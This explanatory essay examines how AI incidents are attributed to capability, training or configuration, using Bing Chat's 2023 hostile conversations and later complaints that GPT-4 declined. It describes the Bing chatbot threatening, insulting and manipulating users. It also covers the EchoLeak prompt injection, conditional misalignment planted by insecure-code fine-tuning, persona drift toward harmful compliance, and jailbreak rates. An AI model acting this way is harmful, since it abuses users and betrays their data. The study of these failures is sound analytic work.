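# How public incidents of AI misbehavior were explained: capability, training or configuration

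## How a chatbot's behavior is produced and what counts as its cause

A chatbot is a program that talks with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok) run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of these systems have misbehaved in public. Microsoft's Bing Chat turned hostile toward its users in 2023, Grok praised Hitler in 2025, and in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers.

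After an incident like that, someone has to say why it happened. An attribution is a claim about what caused a piece of model behavior. It affects what the developer repairs and whether people should expect the fault to come back. Most attributions are one of three kinds: the system could not have done better (a capability limit), training gave the model a bad tendency (a training cause), or someone set it up badly (a configuration cause). Judging between them requires knowing something about what goes into a single reply.

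### The layers behind one answer

The first layer is pretraining. A developer starts with a neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and adjusts them until the network predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. The model also learns much that nobody would have chosen to teach it, because a collection that large contains abuse and nonsense.

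A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into one by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of example conversations, and then usually by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher score (the reward signal) more likely. The score might come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for this stage as a patchwork of separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior but also containing accidental patterns. In the data for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

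After this the weights normally stay fixed until the next release. Everything further along surrounds them.

The system prompt comes next. It consists of instructions that the operator places before the user's words and that users normally do not see. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with such a prompt, and updates to it do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Two products with the same weights can therefore behave differently.

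The conversation so far also affects the answer. The model's weights don't record what a user typed a minute ago, so the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one, and often adds web pages, search results or files. The model receives all this as one long text, so a sentence on a web page can steer its answer. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in such material, a technique called prompt injection.

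*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs as they pass, followed by slower, more thorough checks on flagged conversations. Developers layer safeguards like these deliberately so that if one fails, another may hold, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A bad reply that reaches the public has therefore often got past several layers, and any of them could be blamed.

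The serving software spreads requests over many machines and picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Serving can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's tendencies. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real production incidents, lists faults that include bad machines, memory leaks, cache errors and unbalanced traffic routing. An agent also has a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, files and network access.

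Last come the user's own words, the only layer that the user fully sees.

### What each kind of cause predicts

A training cause lies in the model's weights, while a configuration cause lies in the instructions, connected tools, filters, serving software and permissions around them. A capability limit means that the system could not do better on the task even when set up and prompted well. It is harder to separate from the other two because abilities also come from training, so in one sense the limit is in the weights too, and because a bad setup can make a capable model perform below its best.

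Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan draw the lines differently in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They group the system prompt with the training data, because both stay the same from one use to the next, and put tools and retrieved information in another group, though they say the line between the groups can blur. Separating the weights from their surroundings is useful in practice because a developer can often swap one and keep the other fixed.

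That makes the three kinds of cause testable, at least roughly. A configuration cause should start and stop with a change of setup, and it should spare other products that run the same model under a different setup. A training cause should follow the model into other products and other prompts, and it should arrive or depart with a new set of weights. A capability limit should persist under good prompting and repeated tries. (Asking the chatbot why it misbehaved is no shortcut, since chatbots' accounts of themselves are unreliable.)

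Each of these predictions can mislead.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gave an early working definition that separates misalignment from limited capability. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user wants A, even though it could have output A and could tell which of the two the user wanted. Codex, for example, tended to write worse code than it could when the prompt contained subtle bugs, so someone who saw only that code would have underrated the model. The gap between its output and its ability grew with the size of the model, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little.

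Researchers usually look for hidden ability by asking a model the same question many times. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sampled several answers to each question and counted it as solvable if the model got more than half of them right. The cutoff is a convention, and a model that succeeds four times in ten plainly has some ability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) took at least 30 samples per question in most of its experiments and split the errors into a consistent part (the model keeps making the same mistake) and an inconsistent part (the answers scatter). Running the model again can often fix a scattered failure but does little for a consistent one, so a consistent failure can look like a capability limit.

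A model can answer a question wrongly every time and still have the ability to answer it correctly. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 2+5=7?" twenty times, and it answered no every time. When they dropped the first word and asked "2+5=7?", it never answered no, so the model can obviously add. Something about the phrasing of the first question triggers a habit of contradicting the user, which the researchers could not have found by repeating that question without rewording it.

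A training cause is only an inference for Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish its training data, but the same researchers could check for one in Tülu 3. That model denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and they traced the denial to about 250 training examples that correct false premises, such as the one in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. When they trained versions of the model on different mixtures of data, removing those examples or adding ones that accept true premises made the false denials rarer. This is about as strong as evidence for a training cause gets, and obtaining it required both the training data and the means to retrain the model.

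However, a behavior caused by training may appear only under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and code with hidden security holes. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the misaligned share rose to 25%. With the same system prompt, the share was 22.3% for a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code.

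A company that bought this model without knowing its history could easily mistake configuration for the source of its vicious answers. The answers would start when the company added a harmless formatting instruction and stop when it removed the instruction, but the tendency came from the training data and would remain in the weights. System prompts can also hide a fault. When Murray and colleagues ran Claude models under Anthropic's published system prompts, the strange behaviors became much rarer but did not disappear. A fault in the weights can therefore show up in the bare model but hardly at all in the app, even though both use the same weights.

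People often offer a fourth explanation, that users manipulated the system. The incident-reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, lists intentional misuse and human error among its causes. But manipulation describes only the input, not why it worked. The reason it worked has to be one of the other three explanations: capability, if the model could not recognize the trick; training, if it had left the model too willing to go along; or configuration, if a filter that should have caught the attempt was missing.

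### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A company replaces its chatbot's model and rewrites the system prompt. It then tests all four combinations of old and new models and prompts, using enough conversations to make the effect of chance negligible, and counts the bad replies per 100.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 3 | 30 |

The new prompt alone adds one bad reply per 100, and the new model alone adds two. The original rate was one per 100, so the two changes together would raise it to 4 if their effects added up. The rate with both is 30, so 26 of the 29 extra bad replies occur only when both changes are present.

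Now suppose the company restores the old prompt and keeps the new model. Bad replies fall from 30 to 3, a drop of 90%, and an engineer reasonably concludes that the prompt was the problem. But if the company had instead restored the old model and kept the new prompt, bad replies would have fallen to 2, and a different engineer would have blamed the model. A successful fix shows that the thing fixed was a cause of the fault, but not that it was the only one.

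There is also no natural way to divide the blame between the prompt and the model. If the prompt changed in January and the model in March, the prompt seems to have added 1 and the model 28. If the dates were reversed, the model would seem to have added 2 and the prompt 27. The final system and its behavior are the same either way, but the complaints begin after the second change, so people will blame that one. Averaging over the two orders gives the prompt 14 and the model 15, but an engineer couldn't learn from those averages what to repair.

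Even with the old prompt restored, the new model gives three times as many bad replies as its predecessor. Worse, it is still vulnerable to prompts like the one that was removed, so the next team to write one will get the thirty bad replies again.

Most real investigations have less data than this table contains. A developer in a hurry reverts whatever is easiest to revert and stops when the complaints stop, having measured perhaps two of the four cells. Small samples are also a problem, because with only 100 replies per combination, nobody could reliably tell a count of 1 from a count of 3, though a count of 30 would stand out.

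### Triggers and enabling conditions

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, use the example of phenylketonuria, a disorder that causes intellectual disability. It occurs only in people who have certain gene variants and eat a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein. Nearly everyone eats such a diet but few people carry the variants, so the variants account for almost all the difference in who falls ill, and doctors call the disease genetic. That label is accurate, but the treatment is a change of diet, so someone who relied on the label to find a treatment would look in the wrong place.

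The same paper separates causes that are events from causes that are states. For AI incidents, the useful form of this distinction is between a trigger and an enabling condition. The trigger is the event that set off the incident, such as an edited prompt, a new release or a hostile message. An enabling condition is a state without which the trigger would have had little effect, such as a tendency in the weights or a permission that nobody had revoked. Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that system factors "predispose" agents to failure and contextual factors "precipitate" it.

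EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal a user's confidential data. The email was the trigger. The conditions were that Copilot read incoming mail, that its filters caught neither the instructions coming in nor the data going out, and that the model followed a stranger's commands. "Prompt injection" is an accurate name, but it describes only the attacker's part. Microsoft could not stop people from writing malicious emails, but it could change the other conditions, and it fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

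The cause people name depends partly on what they want to do about the problem. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a paper on individual differences, compares two people looking for the causes of fires, both of whom reach valid answers. An investigator looks for the spark, because oxygen and fuel are nearly always present. A city administrator who wants fewer fires looks at stored paper and overloaded wiring. After an AI incident, the engineer on call wants to find the trigger, because removing it ends the emergency, whereas a customer deciding whether to rely on the model next year gets more use from knowing the conditions that made the incident possible.

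The shares of responsibility assigned to different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. *The causal pie model*, which applies an idea from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman to biology, gives the example of a household lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of the five puts the light out, so each is fully responsible for the light, and the total is 500%. Likewise, a chatbot's prompt and its training can both cause its behavior, and showing that one did doesn't make the other less responsible.

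Incident records tend to list one cause even when there were several. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* classified any incident with several causes under whichever one appeared first in the incident's summary, which is workable for statistics but arbitrary as an explanation. Sidhu and colleagues quote the European Commission's reporting template as using the singular: "What is the likely cause?" The OECD form is better because it distinguishes between an AI system that was a direct cause and one that was a contributing factor.

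### "Tuning," "bug" and "glitch"

Public explanations seldom use the vocabulary of layers. They use shorter words, and the shorter words fit almost anywhere.

"Tuning" is the most ambiguous term, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights but tuning doesn't necessarily. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic writes that it started "tuning Claude Code", its coding agent, before a model release, meaning that it adjusted the harness and the product around the model. A reader who knew the word from machine learning could easily take it to mean retraining.

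The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of that episode that the harness was to blame, not the models. His summary is right about where the faulty changes were, but it omits that one of them, an instruction limiting the length of replies, was Anthropic's response to the new model being wordier than its predecessor. That wordiness explains why the company wrote the instruction but not the damage that followed, since the 3% drop Anthropic measured in one evaluation also appeared in the older model.

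"Bug" suggests a mistake in a line of code that someone can find and delete. Sometimes that is the cause, but people also use the word for behaviors a model learned from its training data, which can't be fixed by deleting a line of code. Murray and colleagues ask developers to treat unexpected behaviors "not as isolated bugs" but as signals about the structure of the training data. "Glitch" is even vaguer. It suggests that the fault was brief and unintended, but the cause could be a failing machine, a careless prompt or a badly chosen reward.

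Even the term "configuration" can mislead. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* lists invalid weights among model configuration failures. This is sensible for an engineer who runs servers, since the remedy for a wrong or damaged weights file is to load the right one, but a reader might think the problem was in a settings menu.

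## Bing Chat's hostile conversations, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot could search the web, read what it found and discuss it over several messages. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a preview group, and within days some of its members were posting screenshots of the chatbot insulting them.

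### What the chatbot wrote

Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to reveal some of its instructions and posted them on Twitter. In a later conversation, the chatbot brought this up, called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put this exchange first in a collection of examples, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023).

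Another tester asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because it was still 2022. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023), the chatbot gave the correct date when asked directly, but in the argument it insisted that it was February 2022. When the tester mentioned a phone that showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus. It also called the tester "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023).

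In a conversation with Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, Bing Chat first complained about news coverage of its errors. It then called O'Brien ugly, short and overweight, and finally compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, as WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) reported.

The most famous conversation took place on Valentine's Day, when Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked with the chatbot for about two hours. The newspaper published the whole transcript, which was some 10,000 words long according to The Ringer (2023). The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney (a Microsoft codename), that it wanted to break its rules and become human, that it loved Roose, and that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave it. Roose wrote that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere" (*A Conversation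 With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, The New York Times, 2023).

The transcript gives a slightly different impression, because it shows what Roose asked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular review of AI news, went through it in *AI #1* (2023). Roose had asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and then about that self's dark wishes. Later he professed friendship and asked for a secret it had never told anyone, and the chatbot answered that it was in love.

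### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft explained the hostile replies about a week after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside "our designed tone". Microsoft gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes tried to match the tone of the questions. Microsoft added that the tone-matching took so much prompting that most people would never run into it.

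The first cause is a capability limit, since the model lost its place in a long text. The second is a tendency the model must have learned in training, though Microsoft didn't describe it that way. Both remedies Microsoft suggested in the post, a tool for clearing the conversation and finer control for the user, were configuration changes.

Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive responsible for the product, gave a more exact explanation on Twitter. He wrote that there was a problem with the tags that mark who wrote what in the text sent to the model. After several rude or strange messages, the model could lose track of who was speaking and start predicting the user's next message instead of answering. If the user had been arguing, the model continued the argument. This explanation would put part of the fault in the software around the model. It accounts fairly well for rudeness that mirrored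 the user's, but less well for the declaration of love to Roose, who had not expressed love to the model.

By February 18 Microsoft had capped the use of Bing Chat, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Users could have five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and its reply. After the fifth turn they had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later the limits were six turns per session and 60 per day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

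### Does length explain it?

Two of the four conversations fit Microsoft's account. Roose's transcript runs to 10,000 words. With fewer than 15 questions, each exchange would have averaged nearly 700 words, so the session almost certainly had 15 or more. The Associated Press described O'Brien's conversation as long-running and wrote that the chatbot grew more hostile as the reporter pressed for explanations. But the trouble in Roose's session started well before the chatbot declared its love. Mowshowitz's summary mentions only seven questions up to the chatbot's list of destructive acts it might commit, which vanished from the screen moments later. Roose probably asked more than seven, but this was early in a two-hour conversation.

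The other two cases fit this explanation badly. The part of the *Avatar* quarrel that The Decoder recounted took only a handful of messages, and the chatbot gave the false date in reply to an ordinary question about film times, so there was no hostile tone to mirror. The chatbot could also give the correct date, so it was not simply ignorant of it. In von Hagen's case, the trigger appears to have been the student's own tweet, which the chatbot had found online.

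Hubinger's collection has another case of this kind, in which a user asked the chatbot to translate a Russian text. The chatbot found the text's source, refused the request and protested that it was not sick or violent. Because it was responding to a translation request, it probably did not need 15 questions to reach this point.

Exact turn counts are often impossible, because most of the examples survive as screenshots that may leave out earlier messages. But several of the cases involved web search, which Microsoft's post does not mention. Von Hagen's tweet was about Bing Chat, the Russian text apparently was too, and O'Brien's conversation became hostile over news coverage of the chatbot's mistakes. If the chatbot retrieved a report of its own misbehavior, that report could influence its next answer. This would be a configuration cause that a limit on turns would not address.

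The cap was also a poor test of the explanation. Microsoft had named 15 questions as the danger point but set the limit at five, which suggests that it either wanted a wide safety margin or doubted the number. At about the same time, it changed the chatbot to reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation when asked about Sydney or its feelings. If hostile replies became rarer after that, either change could have been responsible. A cap would also help under nearly any explanation, because even a badly trained model has less opportunity to go wrong in five turns than in fifty.

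Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the hostile conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among the million people who had by then tested the chatbot. He may well have been right about the proportion, but outsiders couldn't check it because people post only their strange conversations. Long sessions were less unusual than Microsoft's account made them sound. If each of a million testers had held one conversation, and 1% of those had run to 50 or more messages, there would have been 10,000 long conversations.

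### The complaint from November 2022

Microsoft also made a claim about testing, arguing in its first-week post that this kind of product "can't be done solely in the lab". Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, went further and told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

People then found a thread on a Microsoft support forum, now offline but archived, in which a user in India named Deepa Gupta had complained about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Gupta posted the complaint on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched. Willison (2023) quoted one of the chatbot's replies, which included "I am perfect and superior." In another reply, it told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) noted that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but that they resembled what Roose and others had seen. Microsoft did confirm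 that Sydney, a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020, was a precursor of the new Bing.

The thread lends some support to Microsoft's view that a hostile tone prompts hostile replies. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023), Gupta also grew aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it. But the first provocation was mild. By Gupta's account, the chatbot had initially turned rude over a comparison with a robot named Sofia.

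Strictly speaking, Gupta's complaint does not weaken the claim about laboratories very much, because Gupta was a member of the public and this is another case of a user finding the fault. But it does show that the fault could have come to light before the February release, since Microsoft had a clear description of it on its own website eleven weeks earlier.

It is harder to say whether anyone in a position to act on it read it. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". That can't be true of what users had reported, but it may honestly describe what reached the team. The employee who answered Gupta on the forum seemed to have no idea what the chatbot was. But The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive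 replies that dated back to November, which would mean that the people doing the tuning knew about the problem.

Microsoft had also done relevant laboratory testing. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering for the new model, described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user and held thousands of conversations with Bing. Parakhin later conceded that the simulated users were less creative than real ones and "very nice by default". The testing didn't find the fault, but a different simulator might have.

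The thread also bears on the cause, because Microsoft said that the Indian tests used earlier models. If the version that abused Gupta ran on a different model from the one that abused O'Brien, the trouble probably came from something the two versions shared, such as the instructions or the conversations used for fine-tuning. Parakhin said that development moved gradually from a model partly built by Microsoft to OpenAI's best model. But Microsoft never said which model was running that November, and it had seen OpenAI's new model the summer before, so it can't be established that the two versions ran on different models.

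### An unfinished model or a bad prompt

Outsiders looked for the cause in the model's training. Hubinger thought the fine-tuning seemed strikingly poor, since many of the failures were absent or milder in ChatGPT. Hubinger's post also raised "the scary hypothesis", that Bing ran on a larger model and that hostile, goal-directed behavior is harder to remove from larger models.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied with a more detailed theory, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #1*. Branwen proposed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Branwen thought Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. Live search results added unpredictable text to every conversation.

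According to the theory, fine-tuning on dialogues teaches a model to continue conversations the way such conversations usually go. The model continues a polite conversation politely, but once an odd or angry message appears, the most likely continuation is more of the same, and the oddness builds up. Training on ratings penalizes such replies, which gives the model some tendency to return to its usual manner. Branwen saw this buildup in Bing and the return to the usual manner in ChatGPT.

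The evidence for the theory was circumstantial. Microsoft had had little time to build a ratings pipeline of its own. Bing's replies were full of the repetitive phrasing typical of models not trained on such ratings. Bird's fairly thorough account of the safety work mentioned fine-tuning and filters but never reinforcement learning. That omission is weak evidence, but the theory also predicted that the model was GPT-4, which outsiders could soon check. This was not obvious at the time. The Decoder had taken Bing's mistake about the date as a sign that it ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

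Branwen was right about the model Bing used. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it.

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal added a second piece of evidence by reporting that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* both summarized the story this way. Branwen took the report as proof that Microsoft had skipped the human-feedback stage, but it doesn't prove that. The Journal relied on unnamed people, in an article about friction between the two companies, and people at OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying they had warned Microsoft. "Without further training" could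 also mean either that the stage was missing or that there had been too little of it.

The report counts against Hubinger's scary hypothesis, at least in its strong form. OpenAI reportedly advised that reducing the bizarre answers would take time and more training. If OpenAI had thought the hostility came from the model's size, it would have had no reason to expect more training to help.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a third version of the explanation. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to remove those guardrails. Under Branwen's theory, Microsoft had nothing to remove, because the guardrails that mattered were in ChatGPT's weights and Microsoft had started from different weights.

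Other observers blamed the system prompt. The rules that von Hagen and others extracted were long and gave the chatbot the name Sydney. They reportedly required it to keep the rules secret and resist manipulation, and a model with such instructions might well treat anyone who asked about them as an attacker. The chatbot also kept calling its rules "confidential and permanent", even when their permanence was irrelevant to the question, as if it were repeating the prompt's wording.

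Parakhin disputed that the leaked text was the real prompt, saying the real one would have contained sample conversations. Branwen suspected that the model had made up much of it. But users repeatedly extracted nearly the same text, and it changed when Microsoft updated the product, which is hard to explain if the model was inventing it. Most likely the leaked text was partly genuine. The prompt theory fits von Hagen's conversation best and does little to explain the *Avatar* quarrel, where nobody had asked about rules.

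Nobody has publicly tested these explanations. A test would have required running the same model under a different prompt, a further-trained model under the same prompt, and both with the search engine switched off. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could do that. Microsoft unintentionally came fairly close in March 2023, when it gave most users a choice of chat modes and kept a tenth of them as a control group. According to Parakhin, however, the modes differed in both their fine-tuning and their prompts, so even a large difference between the groups would not have shown which one caused it.

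Under-training is still the best supported of the competing explanations, because Microsoft confirmed its boldest claim, about which model Bing Chat used. But it remains an inference that the missing training caused the hostility.

### Later experiments on drifting personas

Research on persona drift, a model's tendency to slide away from its intended character during a conversation, has since provided a kind of indirect test of Microsoft's explanation. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, supplied one of the tools for this research. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which starts from a plain description of a trait. Researchers record a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in answers that show the trait and in answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.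 Researchers can use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

This work dealt mainly with character changes caused by fine-tuning. The main source on long conversations is *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activations across those roles from the activations when it responded in its normal manner. The result was a single direction, the "assistant axis". A model's position along this axis indicates how far the model is from its default character.

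The researchers then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three tested models, which had no system prompt. There were 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default when the subject was programming or writing, but all three drifted far from it when the simulated user worked through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. This drift occurred with each of the three models that played the user.

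This part of the evidence supports Microsoft's explanation. Roose's questions about rules, feelings and a shadow self were the type that produced drift, and like the simulated users, he didn't need any special trick. The models' replies after drifting also resembled Sydney's. Llama told a lonely user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and Sydney had told Roose much the same.

The finding on what causes the drift is less favorable to Microsoft's explanation. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position thus depended mostly on what the user had just written and much less on its earlier position. Length seems to matter mainly because long conversations tend to reach difficult subjects. The drift also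 appeared within 15 turns, the point at which the risk began according to Microsoft.

In a second experiment of only two turns, the model first adopted a role and answered a harmless question, then received a harmful request. The further its first reply lay from the default character, the more often it complied with the harmful request (the correlations ran from 0.39 to 0.52). Distance didn't fully explain compliance, because the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles lay about equally far from the default. So a single message that puts the model in the wrong role can have the effect Microsoft attributed to fifteen messages. A retrieved article about the unhinged Sydney could plausibly have done this, though nobody has tested it.

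Earlier work suggests that conversation length matters more. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from personas set by system prompts within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to the model paying less attention to the prompt as the conversation grew. If Bing behaved likewise, Microsoft was right that long sessions weakened its control. But the same result counts against the theory that the prompt created Sydney, because a character that depended on the prompt should have faded over Roose's two-hour conversation, and it grew stronger instead.

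A search or a practical request could bring Bing out of the Sydney character, but not always for long. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, found that a search result tended to end the persona, as though the latest answer counted most. This matches what Lu and colleagues measured. Near the end of his conversation, Roose asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice, then went back to saying "I just want to love you". In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a series of practical questions brought Qwen out of the role of a crooked information broker enough that it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Sydney's relapse looks more like the accumulation of errors that Branwen described, although Roose made only one practical request.

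These findings come from three models other than Bing Chat's. They were fully trained, well short of the frontier in 2026, and had neither a search engine nor a secret list of rules. They still drifted, which somewhat weakens the claim that only an under-trained model would. The study also bears on what Scott told Roose, because Lu and colleagues produced the drift entirely in the lab, with simulated users. They had better simulators than Microsoft did in 2022, but they used the method Bird had described.

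The resemblance also has a limit. The drifting models in Lu and colleagues' case studies became clingy and agreeable, flattering users' delusions and promising to stay with them forever. None of them insisted on the wrong year or compared the user to Hitler. Persona drift is therefore a fair explanation of Bing's conversation with Roose, but a much poorer one of its conversations with O'Brien and the person who wanted to see *Avatar*.

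## Complaints that ChatGPT and Claude had gotten worse, 2023 to 2026

Most complaints about chatbots are more mundane than the ones about Bing. Users report that a model they rely on has started to write sloppy code, ignore instructions or stop halfway through a task. These complaints spread among GPT-4's users in the spring of 2023 and have recurred several times since, about both ChatGPT and Claude. Users can't tell from a bad answer alone whether the model has lost an ability, further training has changed its habits, or the servers are running it incorrectly.

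### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In July 2023, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published what looked like the first solid evidence of a decline. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions, which was possible because OpenAI let programmers use dated copies of its models, called snapshots. The first version of the paper tested the models on identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. GPT-4 did much worse in June on the primes and the code, and many readers concluded that the model was getting dumber.

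The code task used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programming solutions automatically. The prompt asked for code only. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March but 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but the marks are not valid Python, so the programs failed to run.

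A revised version of the paper, from October 2023, also reported scores with the extra text removed. On that measure, GPT-4 rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The sample was small, since with 50 problems this is a change from 26 correct answers to 35, but the result doesn't suggest that the model had become worse at programming. Someone copying code out of a chat window would hardly have noticed the extra text, while a company whose software ran the model's code directly would have found its product broken.

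Formatting could also make a model look better than it was. On a task that required looking up facts in Wikipedia, GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but consistently capitalized the first letter.

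Some of the other changes were probably deliberate. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often declined by saying that an AI has no personal opinions. It also complied with a popular prompt for getting around its safety training 31% of the time, down from 78%. OpenAI might call this an improvement even if a user who wanted an opinion would call it a decline. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

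### A test that used only primes

The best-known objection came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they pointed out that all 500 questions in the arithmetic task, such as "Is 17077 prime?", used prime numbers. They therefore tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in its March version and "composite" in its June version, while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

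The following invented answers show the effect. The older model calls every number prime, and the newer one calls every number composite.

| Number | Correct answer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,009 | prime | prime | composite |
| 1,013 | prime | prime | composite |
| 1,019 | prime | prime | composite |
| 1,147 (31 × 37) | composite | prime | composite |
| 1,517 (37 × 41) | composite | prime | composite |
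| 1,763 (41 × 43) | composite | prime | composite |
| Score on the primes | | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Score on all six | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A test that stopped after the third row would show a total collapse, although neither model can tell a prime from a composite.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was roughly what had happened to GPT-4. In the answers they examined, the model listed the divisors it should try, then answered without trying them. On this reading, both versions had the same capability limit, and only their default guess had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that fine-tuning caused the change, since one version might have seen more questions about primes and the other more about composites. They also argued that developers don't repeat pretraining, so a model's capabilities should hold steady while regular fine-tuning changes its behavior.

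### What the revised paper added

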